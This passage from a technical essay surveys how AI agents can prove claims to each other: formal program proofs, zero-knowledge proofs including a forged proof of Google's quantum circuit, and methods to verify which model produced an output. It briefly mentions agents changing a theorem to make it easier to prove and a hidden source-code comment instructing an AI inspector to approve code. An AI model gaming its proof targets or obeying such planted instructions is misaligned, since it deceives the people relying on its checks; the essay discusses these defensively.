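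These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models had a fixed number of attempts to correct their errors, whereas recent agents can work for days. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to act as project manager. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude had proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, largely autonomously.

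CLEVER and VERINA, two Lean benchmarks from 2025, also require the model to write the specification, which VERINA scores separately from the proof. A good specification must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so a sorting specification that accepts an empty list as the output for a non-empty input would fail. When Ye and colleagues released VERINA, the best model got about half of the specifications right but fewer than one in twenty of the proofs.

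Proofs were the weaker part then, but that no longer seems true for large projects. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, two of the people behind the Rust pipeline, write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce.

### Do the results depend on clean problems?

Benchmark results once supported the sceptical view that AI provers do well only on problems with clean mathematical statements, which most software doesn't have. Leading provers were already solving more than 90% of miniF2F's competition problems, far above the launch score for Lean programs. Even within the vericoding benchmark, the models did better on a curated set of algorithms and data structures, where together they solved 44.2% of the Lean problems.

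The software results from late 2026 are strong evidence against the sceptic's view of programs. Nobody wrote the 123 libraries with proofs in mind. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success with the unmodified code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Google DeepMind's agents proved, among other things, that libsignal has forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that users have to trust.

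The sceptic is closer to the truth about the statements. Each of these projects could draw on something that already existed:

- Anthropic and Theorem used fuzz tests and, for zlib, a published standard.
- DeepMind used security properties that cryptographers had defined long before.
- Harmonic's Aristotle, according to Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, fixed bugs in a C library for large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The original served as the specification.

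People also kept control of what the agents were proving. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used 1,595 agent sessions to verify one function of a compression library. The agents wrote the proofs, but people had the final say on the specifications. DeepMind likewise had people guide the agent that wrote its specifications. Axiom, a company whose agents write Lean proofs, requires human review of both the specification and the translation of the code. It also uses Comparator to stop its agents from changing the theorem to make it easier to prove.

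Models can still find bugs without this supervision. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to formalise a piece of software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real but point out that such a run checks the software against a model and a specification that the AI chose, so it does not show that the software is correct.

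That choice is riskier between two agents because the agency's agent could gain from a weak specification. For a new kind of contract, there may also be no test suite, standard or older version to compare the specification with.

### The cost in a live exchange

A family waiting for a quote will tolerate a delay of seconds or perhaps minutes. These are rough estimates of how long an agent would need:

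| What the agent has to prove | Likely time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A booking stays within a spending limit | Seconds or less | z3 took about a third of a second per query in Philipp's tests |
| A small new program is memory-safe | Hours, sometimes days | About ten entry points a day across the library project |
| A new protocol or large library meets a detailed specification | Days to weeks | 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem |

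An agent can therefore prove routine arithmetic during a negotiation, but it should usually have proofs about programs ready beforehand. Templates make this possible. A template is a theorem with blanks for the details of a particular deal, such as this one:

for every limit L ≥ 0 and every sequence of payments: if the program starts with spent = 0 and pays p only when spent + p ≤ L, then spent ≤ L at all times

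The agency proves once that its payment program follows this rule. For the family's trip, the agents set L to 2,000 euros. If the flight costs 900 euros and the hotel 1,050, the only remaining check is that 900 + 1,050 ≤ 2,000.

category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a real proof of this kind. It shows, for a model of a blockchain, that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fees when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025 and covers every transaction in the model. The company thinks that AI agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

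Reusing a proof also spreads its cost. A proof about the agency's booking program that costs 5,000 euros in computing would be far too expensive for one holiday, but over 10,000 bookings it comes to 50 cents each. Leip makes a similar point about the checker and the model of the processor, which are one-time costs for many programs. Lean's *ArkLib* describes a shared library of cryptographic definitions and proofs that other projects can build on.

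Proved components don't always fit together, though. The folding proof assumes that every input is smaller than the prime *p* and that *p*² is less than 2^64, so that products fit into 64 bits. Using the component in a program requires a proof that the program meets these conditions. Early in their project, Klaus and colleagues couldn't combine their tools and libraries because each required a different version of Lean.

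Updates add further work, because an agency that changes its program every week would need a new proof every week. It would take less work to put the payment rule in a small component that rarely changes, and prove that no other part of the program can make a payment.

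## Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

The family's agent can read every certificate described so far, which is a problem if the agency wants to keep its source code secret. A proof about a program tends to reveal how the program works. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh note in *zkPi* that such proofs often rely on invariants closely tied to the program's design. The family may also want to show that it can afford a package without revealing its spending limit, or that the children have the vaccinations a country requires without handing over their medical records.

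Zero-knowledge proofs keep such evidence hidden. Most practical ones are also succinct, meaning the proof is short and quick to check even if the evidence is very large. The prover usually commits to its secret data, turns the claim into equations about that data, and shows that the equations hold at a random point.

### Committing first, then checking at a random point

The prover can commit to data by publishing a hash of the data combined with a long random number. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same string, so the prover can't change the data afterwards. The random number stops the verifier from guessing the data and checking the guess against the published hash.

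The sorting example shows why a random point helps. The agency holds the prices 120, 80, 120 and wants to show that its sorted list 80, 120, 120 contains the same ones. For any number *r*, take the difference between each price and *r*, and multiply the differences together:

(120 − r)(80 − r)(120 − r)  and  (80 − r)(120 − r)(120 − r)

The order of the factors makes no difference, so the two products are equal for every *r*. At *r* = 10, both are 847,000.

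If the agency raises one price and presents 80, 120, 130 as the sorted list, its product at *r* = 10 is 924,000, which differs from the original list's product and so exposes the change. The two lists' products agree only at *r* = 80 and *r* = 120, where both are zero. The proof system that Laufer and colleagues use picks *r* from more than 2^255 numbers, so the chance of picking either value is below 2^−254.

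The test works only if the agency commits to its lists before it knows *r*. If it knew that *r* would be 10, it could present the list 87, 110, 120, because 77 × 100 × 110 is also 847,000. To save a round of messages, the two sides usually compute *r* by hashing the commitment, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The agency can then try new commitments until it gets a convenient *r*, but each attempt has a 2^−254 chance of success, which is too small to matter in practice.

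The verifier doesn't see the lists and can't compute the products itself, so the prover sends the values at *r*, with a short cryptographic proof that they match the commitment. Those values could reveal something about the data, so the prover mixes in random numbers. For example, it can hide a limit of 2,000 euros by picking a secret random number *a* and committing to the line 2000 + *a*·*x*. These systems use wrap-round arithmetic, in which the line's value at any single point other than zero is equally likely to be any number, so the verifier learns nothing about the limit from that value.

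Many of these systems also show that the prover has the evidence. This matters because a proof of a theorem can exist even if nobody has found it.

### Turning a claim into one equation

The price-list test works for one kind of claim. For claims in general, Gabbay translates logic into arithmetic, with zero for true and any positive number for false:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| t = u | (t − u)² |
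| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |
| A holds for every column of a table | The sum of A over the columns |

None of these values is negative, so a sum of them is zero only if every term is zero. A product of them is zero if any factor is zero.

Suppose the agency's agent has to show that a payment satisfies "total = price + fee, and the recipient is 1 or 2", where 1 is the hotel and 2 the airline. The translation is

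(total − price − fee)² + (recipient − 1)² × (recipient − 2)²

and the claim is true exactly when this comes to zero. Here are four payments:

| Price | Fee | Total | Recipient | Value | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 950 | 2 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | True |
| 900 | 50 | 960 | 2 | 100 + 1 × 0 = 100 | False |
| 900 | 50 | 950 | 3 | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 | False |
| 900 | 50 | 948 | 3 | 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 | False |

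The last payment shows why the squares are necessary. Without them, the wrong total would contribute −2 and the wrong recipient 2 × 1 = 2, so the errors would cancel.

Squares are never negative in ordinary arithmetic, but many cryptographic proof systems calculate modulo a large prime, where numbers wrap round as they did in the faulty Linux checker. Modulo 13, for example, 2² + 3² equals 13, which counts as zero, so two false conditions could add up to a true one. A practical version has to prevent this, for example by using a proof system designed for integers. Gabbay suggests one called Zinc.

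The translation also covers calculations with several steps. To prove that 2² = 4, the prover fills in a table in which each column points to the one it builds on:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Builds on column | 1 (ignored) | 1 | 2 |

The equations allow two kinds of column. Either the exponent is 0 and the result is 1, or the exponent is one higher than in the earlier column and the result is the base times the earlier result. Column 3 alone would fail because the steps that lead to it would be missing, even though 2² is 4.

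In Gabbay's design, an agent attaches a certificate to each action it proposes. The certificate identifies the action, the public data, the policy, the compiler version that translated the policy, and the proof system's key and settings. It ends with the proof, which is therefore valid only for that action under that policy. The receiver still has to trust the compiler. Gabbay leaves measuring the overhead of such proofs to future work.

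The receiver also learns only that the prover has numbers that satisfy the equation, not that 900 euros is the hotel's real price. To establish that, the claim needs a further condition, such as that the price appears in a list signed with the hotel's key. A claim about vaccinations would similarly need the clinic's signature on the record. A spending limit has no outside source of this kind, so the family's agent can commit to any number.

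### Proving that a program ran

Writing equations for a long calculation is laborious. With a zkVM, a programmer can write an ordinary program instead and prove what it output. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that reads two private numbers and publishes their sum. If the output is 5, the verifier can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or, because 32-bit sums wrap around, 6 and 4,294,967,295.

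A zkVM works much like the table for 2². It runs the program on a simulated simple processor and records the processor's state after every instruction. A fixed rule determines each state from the one before, so the claim that the program ran correctly becomes a large set of equations between neighbouring states. Agents could use the same method to prove which answer a language model gave, although a model's size means this takes a great deal of computation.

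Gabbay's approach translates the agreed condition directly, without the processor. With a zkVM, the two sides agree on a checking program, which serves as the specification, so any mistake in the program becomes part of what they agreed to.

### Proving that one holds a Lean proof

Laufer and colleagues built zkPi to let a prover show that it has a Lean proof of a public theorem while keeping the proof secret. Lean's kernel normally works out the type of a proof term step by step. In zkPi, the prover works out these steps beforehand and supplies them as secret data, so the equations only have to check that each step follows from earlier ones. This takes far fewer equations than repeating the kernel's search. Terms and steps are stored in numbered tables and refer to each other by number, as in Lean's export format. Random-point tests, including the one for price lists, check that every lookup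 in these tables returned the right entry. For the theorems they tried, Laufer and colleagues put the chance that these tests miss an error below 2^−214.

Every proof takes up 240 bytes, however long the Lean proof is. The time to produce one varies a great deal:

| Theorem | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| "a and b" is equivalent to "b and a" | 23 s | 0.15 s |
| A form of the pigeonhole principle | 3.9 min | 0.96 s |
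| A function that removes duplicates from a list | 25 min | 11 s |
| A theorem about insertion sort | 49 min | 26 s |

The third theorem requires a function whose output has no duplicates and contains exactly the values in the input. It doesn't specify how the function works, so the prover can show that it has a correct function without revealing the code. But the proof doesn't show that this function produced any particular list. For a program that the agency hands over, such as the calendar program, the theorem has to be about the exact bytes the agency sends.

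Laufer and colleagues also tested zkPi on 2,000 theorems from Lean's two main libraries, using a computer with eight cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. It succeeded for 57.9% of the theorems from the standard library and 14.1% of those from mathlib, taking at most 4.5 minutes each. It ran out of memory on more than half of the mathlib theorems, partly because it proves every theorem from first principles, whereas Lean's kernel can rely on theorems it has already checked.

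Another fifth of the mathlib sample failed because zkPi doesn't support quotient types, which Lean uses to treat different objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. zkPi also doesn't support several kinds of data type, including lists whose type records their length and the nested types behind the Collatz bug. The proof isn't completely secret either, because the verifier learns the definitions of any data types in it and an upper limit on the number of steps.

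These results make zkPi suitable for small theorems that an agent prepares in advance. It is far from being able to handle proofs with millions of lines, like the recent ones about open-source libraries. A prover can reduce the work by stating some intermediate results publicly and proving them separately, but each published result reveals a little more about the secret proof.

### Google's secret circuits

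A much larger test of zero-knowledge proofs came from quantum computing. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the traffic on the web. A large enough quantum computer could break it with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. By early 2026, researchers at Google had found a way to do this with far fewer resources than previously estimated.

Google hesitated to publish its result because the details could help attackers, while an estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, as Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. On 31 March, Google therefore announced the figures with a zero-knowledge proof and kept the method secret.

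A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The resource-intensive operations are Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that the whole attack needs no more than 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

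The proofs themselves cover only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. For the version with fewer qubits, the claim was in essence:

we have a circuit with this hash that uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations, and that adds points correctly on 9,024 inputs derived from its own hash

The attack repeats this step 28 times, and each repetition needs another 3 × 2^16 gates to look up a point in a table. The total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the stated 90 million. The proof doesn't include this calculation, so readers have to check it themselves.

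To produce the proof, Google's researchers wrote a program in Rust that reads the secret circuit, computes its hash, generates the test inputs, simulates the circuit on each one and counts the gates. If an answer is wrong or a count is too high, the program stops with an error. They ran the program in SP1, a zkVM from Succinct Labs. SP1 divides a run into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece and combines the proofs. The combined proof is succinct but not zero-knowledge, so Google had SP1 wrap it in a Groth16 proof, which is both.

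Groth16 itself relies on elliptic curves. As Babbush and colleagues acknowledge, somebody with the kind of quantum computer they describe could forge their proof.

### What 9,024 samples can establish

Nobody can test a circuit on every pair of points, but Shor's algorithm doesn't need a perfect circuit. If 1% of the additions are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. A circuit with an error rate above 1% would pass 9,024 independent tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. The same calculation gives the 299 trials of a statistical bound, but the standard of proof here is much stricter.

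The circuit's hash determines the inputs, so Google couldn't choose easy ones directly. But a prover can make a harmless change to the circuit to get a new hash and new inputs, then try again. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition that used the same test, in which contestants added pairs of operations that cancel each other out and searched for a version that passed. This search is hopeless for a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs, but one that is wrong on 0.1% passes about once in 8,300 attempts, which a computer can easily manage.

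The contest's winning circuits did contain such errors. Long and colleagues tested one, adapted for use in the full attack, on 100,000 fresh inputs, and it was right on 99.809%. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), calls the 9,024 tests "finite-sample evidence, not an all-input proof".

An error rate of 0.2% hardly matters for Shor's algorithm, but it would matter a great deal for the agency's payment program, because an attacker would look for inputs that trigger the errors. A claim like "this program never overspends" therefore still needs a formal proof.

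### The forged proof

On 17 April 2026, Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that was apparently better than both of Google's:

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found two mistakes in Google's Rust program and wrote a secret input that exploited them. Google's original verification code accepted the resulting proof, even though the circuit was useless because no quantum computer could run it.

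The first mistake was in how the program read the circuit. Every check in a zkVM adds to the computation needed for the proof, and Google's program skipped the one that confirms the input is well formed. A code from 0 to 17 gives each operation's type. The program looks up this code in two lists of addresses that are next to each other in memory, first to find the instructions that update the gate count and then to find those that carry out the operation. With a code above 17, the first lookup ran past the end of its list into the second, so the program carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it.

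The program's second mistake was not checking that the three qubits of a Toffoli gate were different. If all three are the same qubit, a 1 flips to 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the gate always leaves 0. This erases the old value, which a real quantum operation can't do, because it has to be reversible. Ryan used this gate to build ordinary logic gates, and from these a conventional program for adding points, which is much easier to write than a quantum circuit.

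Ryan's first working version needed 1,288 qubits, which was more than one of Google's circuits needed. Ryan had no more bugs to exploit, so Ryan saved the remaining qubits by dividing in a more compact way. The final circuit contains 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, none of which were counted. According to *quantum zk proof poc*, the documentation of the forgery's code, the proof took about four hours to generate on four Nvidia H100 processors.

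By then Google had corrected its program, and the paper by Babbush and colleagues had a revised version dated 15 April. Trail of Bits states that the bugs don't affect Google's scientific claims. They do weaken the original proof as evidence, since anyone could have produced a similar proof without a quantum circuit.

The cryptography worked as designed. It proved that a particular compiled program had accepted some secret input. But the program was incorrect, so its acceptance didn't establish that the input was a working quantum circuit of a certain size. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust rather than remove it, in this case from experts on quantum computing to programming languages, compilers and proof systems.

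Secrecy made the problem worse, because if Ryan had published the circuit, anyone could have seen that it contained operation codes that don't exist. Reviewers can read a suspicious Lean proof, but with a zero-knowledge proof they can examine only the checking program. Trail of Bits says Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its program's source code.

It would therefore make sense for agents to first prove formally that the checking program is correct, for every input and down to the machine code, and then run it in a zkVM on the secret data. The program and its proof can be public even if the data must stay secret. The zkVM would still be part of the trusted base.

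### What the claim itself gives away

Two months after Google's proof, Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. By late July, contestants in the open competition, many of them working with AI agents, had reduced the count for a slightly simpler version of the task to 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. These open circuits are now better evidence that attacks of this size are possible than the zero-knowledge proof is, because anyone can inspect them.

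Craig Gidney, a co-author of Google's paper, had not expected the secret to last the year. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that Schrottenloher had worked out the key idea from Google's earlier papers. Gidney also thinks that proofs of this kind help competitors because they draw attention to a problem, show that a solution exists, and reveal who has it to anyone willing to use force. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

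His objections apply less to a family's medical records, which nobody can reconstruct from published papers. But claims between agents can also reveal more than intended. Suppose the agency's agent may ask the family's agent to prove "our limit is at least X" for any X it chooses. By halving the range each time, it can find any whole-euro limit up to 2,047 in 11 questions. The agency learns the exact limit even though each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. The two agents therefore have to agree beforehand on which claims each may ask the other to prove, and how often.

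### An AI inspector that sees the secrets

The parties could instead let an AI model read the secret material and report only its verdict. The research organisation Forethought has proposed a version of this called confidential monitoring.

An inspector can judge matters that nobody knows how to write as equations. It could read a child's medical record and decide whether a diving course is safe for them, or search the agency's source code for unfair treatment of customers that the agreed rules don't mention. It can also notice when something looks wrong, and a competent inspector would probably have questioned a quantum circuit with no Toffoli gates and a long list of unknown operation codes.

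In return, the parties have to trust the inspector. Nobody can give an error rate for its judgment comparable to 2^−130, and it provides no evidence for its verdict that the other side could check. The parties also need to know that the agreed model is running with the agreed instructions, and that whoever owns the computer can't read the secrets. Hardware attestation can help if they trust the hardware.

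The material given to the inspector can contain an attack. The agency could hide a comment in its source code that tells the inspector to approve it, much as Ryan hid invalid codes in the circuit. Google could fix its program once it knew about the bugs, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model immune to hidden instructions. The inspector might also reveal too much. A plain yes or no reveals little, but an explanation could repeat part of the medical record.

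For most deals, it makes sense to use zero-knowledge proofs for sums, signatures and other exact conditions, and to leave only the remaining questions to the inspector. For the diving course, a proof can establish that the clinic signed the record and that the record is less than a year old. The inspector then needs to see only the pages about the child's heart and lungs.

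## Proving which model produced an output

The inspector's verdict on the diving course is worth little if somebody has replaced the agreed model with a cheaper one. The same problem arises in ordinary purchases, such as when the travel agency charges extra for itineraries written by a large language model and the family suspects that a smaller one writes them. The family's agent would want evidence for the claim "this output came from model M, with these instructions, on this input".

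Such evidence wouldn't show that the itinerary is right or that M is trustworthy. A large model can recommend a hotel that closed last year, and the proof that the model produced the recommendation would still be valid. If M's developer trained it to favour one hotel chain, every biased answer could come with a correct proof.

The claim also needs an exact meaning. "Model M" has to mean particular weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at a particular precision. Providers often round the weights to save memory (quantisation), and heavy rounding can make the model's answers worse. The instructions have to include any that the agency adds without showing the customer, such as "prefer hotels that pay us commission".

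Language models also choose their words partly at random. The agency could run M twenty times and send the answer that earns it the most, with a valid proof. To prevent this, the family's agent can choose the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, and send it with the request.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that identifying a model from its answers is unreliable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how far a service can drift from what it advertises. When some companies hosted the open model Kimi K2, its tool use matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks stopped models from choosing the most likely words and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

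### Turning a language model into equations

The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. With each output, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces that output from the given input.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual way to prove such sums, called the sumcheck protocol. Say the weights are 3, 1, 5 and 2, the inputs are 2, 4, 1 and 3, and the provider claims that

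3·2 + 1·4 + 5·1 + 2·3 = 21

The provider splits the sum into two halves and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second. The weights 3 and 5 give 3 + 2x, for example, which is 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. It then sends the polynomial

p(x) = (3 + 2x)(2 − x) + (1 + x)(4 − x) = 10 + 4x − 3x²

The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 10 + 11 = 21 and picks a random point, say x = 2. This reduces the four products to two, 7·0 + 3·2, whose sum must equal p(2) = 6. Another round leaves a single product, and the verifier checks its two factors against the commitments. A sum of a billion products takes about 30 rounds.

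If the provider claims 22 instead, it has to send a different polynomial. As with the sorted price lists, the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one at a random point, so the provider then has to defend another false sum. This repeats until the last false sum, which won't match the commitments.

Other steps, such as softmax, are harder to express because the proof system can only add and multiply. Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. For the scores 2 and 1, the first share is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. The proof system cannot calculate e² directly, so the two sides agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries, which make no measurable difference to how well the model predicts text. Division is easier, because the provider can supply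 the result and the proof system can check it by multiplying.

Rounding takes a lot of computation to prove because AI chips round after almost every operation, while the proof system works with exact whole numbers. With two decimal places, 0.37 × 0.52 becomes 37 × 52 = 1,924, in units of a ten-thousandth. To get back to hundredths, the provider writes 1,924 = 19 × 100 + 24 and proves that the remainder, 24, lies between 0 and 99. It must do a similar proof for a huge number of intermediate results.

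The proof system's numbers can also be 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are fastest with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. When Xia and colleagues ran a 2024 system called zkLLM on a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), zkLLM spent 44% of its time recomputing the model's intermediate values in the proof system's arithmetic.

### What these proofs cost in 2026

zkLLM originally took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A model normally needs a new pass for every token it writes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days.

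Newer systems generate the proof after the answer is complete. A single pass over the whole text gives the model's prediction at every position, so one proof can cover them all. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic cryptographers released FlashProve, which can produce such a proof for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses about 17 billion of them for any one token, and the proof can skip the rest.

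FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 processor, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) adds that the provider has to commit to the weights only once, which takes 39 minutes, and that an ordinary home processor can check a proof in 17 seconds.

The table compares FlashProve with other recent systems. DeepProve ran on CPUs and the others ran on GPUs. The start-up Attestable published its figures in August. The times per 1,000 tokens are converted from each system's own figures.

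| System | Parameters | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million | 5.7 min | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 11.6 min | – | 1–3.7 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 80–115 s | – | under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 4.3 min | – | under 0.5 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 6.5 min | under 200 KB | – |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 19 s | 4.4–7.9 MB | 0.2–0.6 s |
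| FlashProve | 400 billion | 9 s | about 19 MB | 17 s |

The zkLLMPoT times cover only the model's main operations. NanoZK isn't in the table because Wang measured it only on small layers. It proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so many machines can prove layers at once. But it took 184 seconds to prove one part of a layer a third as wide as those in the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

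Even with FlashProve, proving which model produced an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing the answer, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That may be acceptable for an important decision, but it's a lot to add to every message in a negotiation.

A fast proof is also useless to an agent that can't examine the rules behind it. In August, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted that Attestable hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its measurements. FlashProve's code is public, and 杨 reports that Lean proofs make up 95% of it. FlashProve's security depends on a hash function rather than elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm wouldn't break it.

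If the weights are secret, the proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. The provider could have committed to a small model padded with zeros to look like a large one. With an open model like Maverick, anyone can rule this out by computing the commitment and comparing it with the provider's.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses test questions. The provider then proves how well the committed model does on them without revealing the weights. A small model padded to look larger would still score like a small model, and the provider couldn't replace it after seeing the questions.

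### Running the model again

A verifier that has the weights can run M itself and compare the results. But the same model doesn't always give the same answer, even with the same seed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model with its random choices switched off answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

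Their method, DiFR, measures how far the provider's tokens are from the ones the verifier would have chosen. At each position, the model gives every candidate token a score. The program then adds a random number derived from the seed, and the highest total wins. For example:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crete | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Malta | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
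| Rhodes | 3.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

The deviation is zero if the provider wrote "Malta" and 0.5 if it wrote "Crete". Differences in rounding usually change the totals very little, so an honest provider should deviate only when two candidates are almost tied. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the deviations over many tokens and compares the result with what honest machines produce.

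The provider does no extra work, and the verifier does less than the provider did, because processing a finished text in one pass is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

DiFR could tell a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when only the model's stored record of the conversation was rounded to 8 bits. On one model, when the honest machines included different kinds of GPU, a simple average of the deviations missed a small increase in the randomness of the token choices, but other ways of combining the deviations caught it.

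The seed makes DiFR harder to fool than a check of how likely M is to write the text. Karvonen and colleagues fooled the simpler check by adjusting the randomness of a rounded model until its text looked as likely as the original model's.

The provider can also send fingerprints, which are compressed versions of the model's internal values for each token. They revealed 4-bit rounding after two tokens and don't require a shared seed. An earlier fingerprint method, *TOPLOC*, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

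But fingerprints show only that M processed the text, not that M wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer and then run M over it once to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save nothing because the provider still has to run M, but their own figures suggest otherwise, since one pass over a finished text is several times cheaper than writing it.

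All of these methods require the verifier, or somebody it trusts, to have M's weights and enough hardware to run M. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the need for that hardware. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The verifier then picks one output value at random and recalculates it from the values that feed into it, using M's weights. It picks one of those values at random and repeats this until it reaches the input.

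Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking values at random throughout the model. This often missed a substitution, because the discrepancies tended to appear only in the late layers. Checking along a path from output to input always includes values from those layers. Rounding differences should also matter less in a path check than when the verifier runs the whole model, because each step starts from the provider's own numbers and the verifier can allow a small tolerance.

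This kind of proof takes milliseconds to produce instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker. It applies only to providers whose model behaves substantially differently from M, so a lightly rounded copy of M might pass. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values and failed, but they don't prove that nobody can. The check also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values.

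If two providers run the same request and at least one is honest, a verifier can settle a disagreement more rigorously. It repeatedly halves the part of the calculation it is searching until it finds the first step where they differ, then recalculates only that step.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and sign a statement about which program it is. The evidence for an answer is then a chain of signatures:

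1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
3. The software creates a new signing key. The chip signs this key, the measurement and a random number from the verifier, which shows that the statement is recent.
4. The software checks the hash of the model's weights, runs the model, and signs the answer together with the input.

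The family's agent checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of an inference program whose source code is public. The agent still has to trust that this program does what it should, since the chip only identifies the program.

Attestation slows the model only slightly. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the running time at between 1 and 1.3 times that of ordinary execution. Companies already use attestation in production. For example, Google's Private AI Compute service gives a server its credentials only after checking the server's attestation, according to noze.

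Attestation is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. Both attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. The TEE.fail researchers recovered the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, the agency could run a small model on any computer and sign a statement that it was running M.

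Manufacturers generally don't promise that their hardware will withstand such attacks. According to noze, Nvidia's documentation for the H100 puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That may be reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers. It is much less reassuring when the agency owns the machine, because the party under suspicion then has physical access to it.

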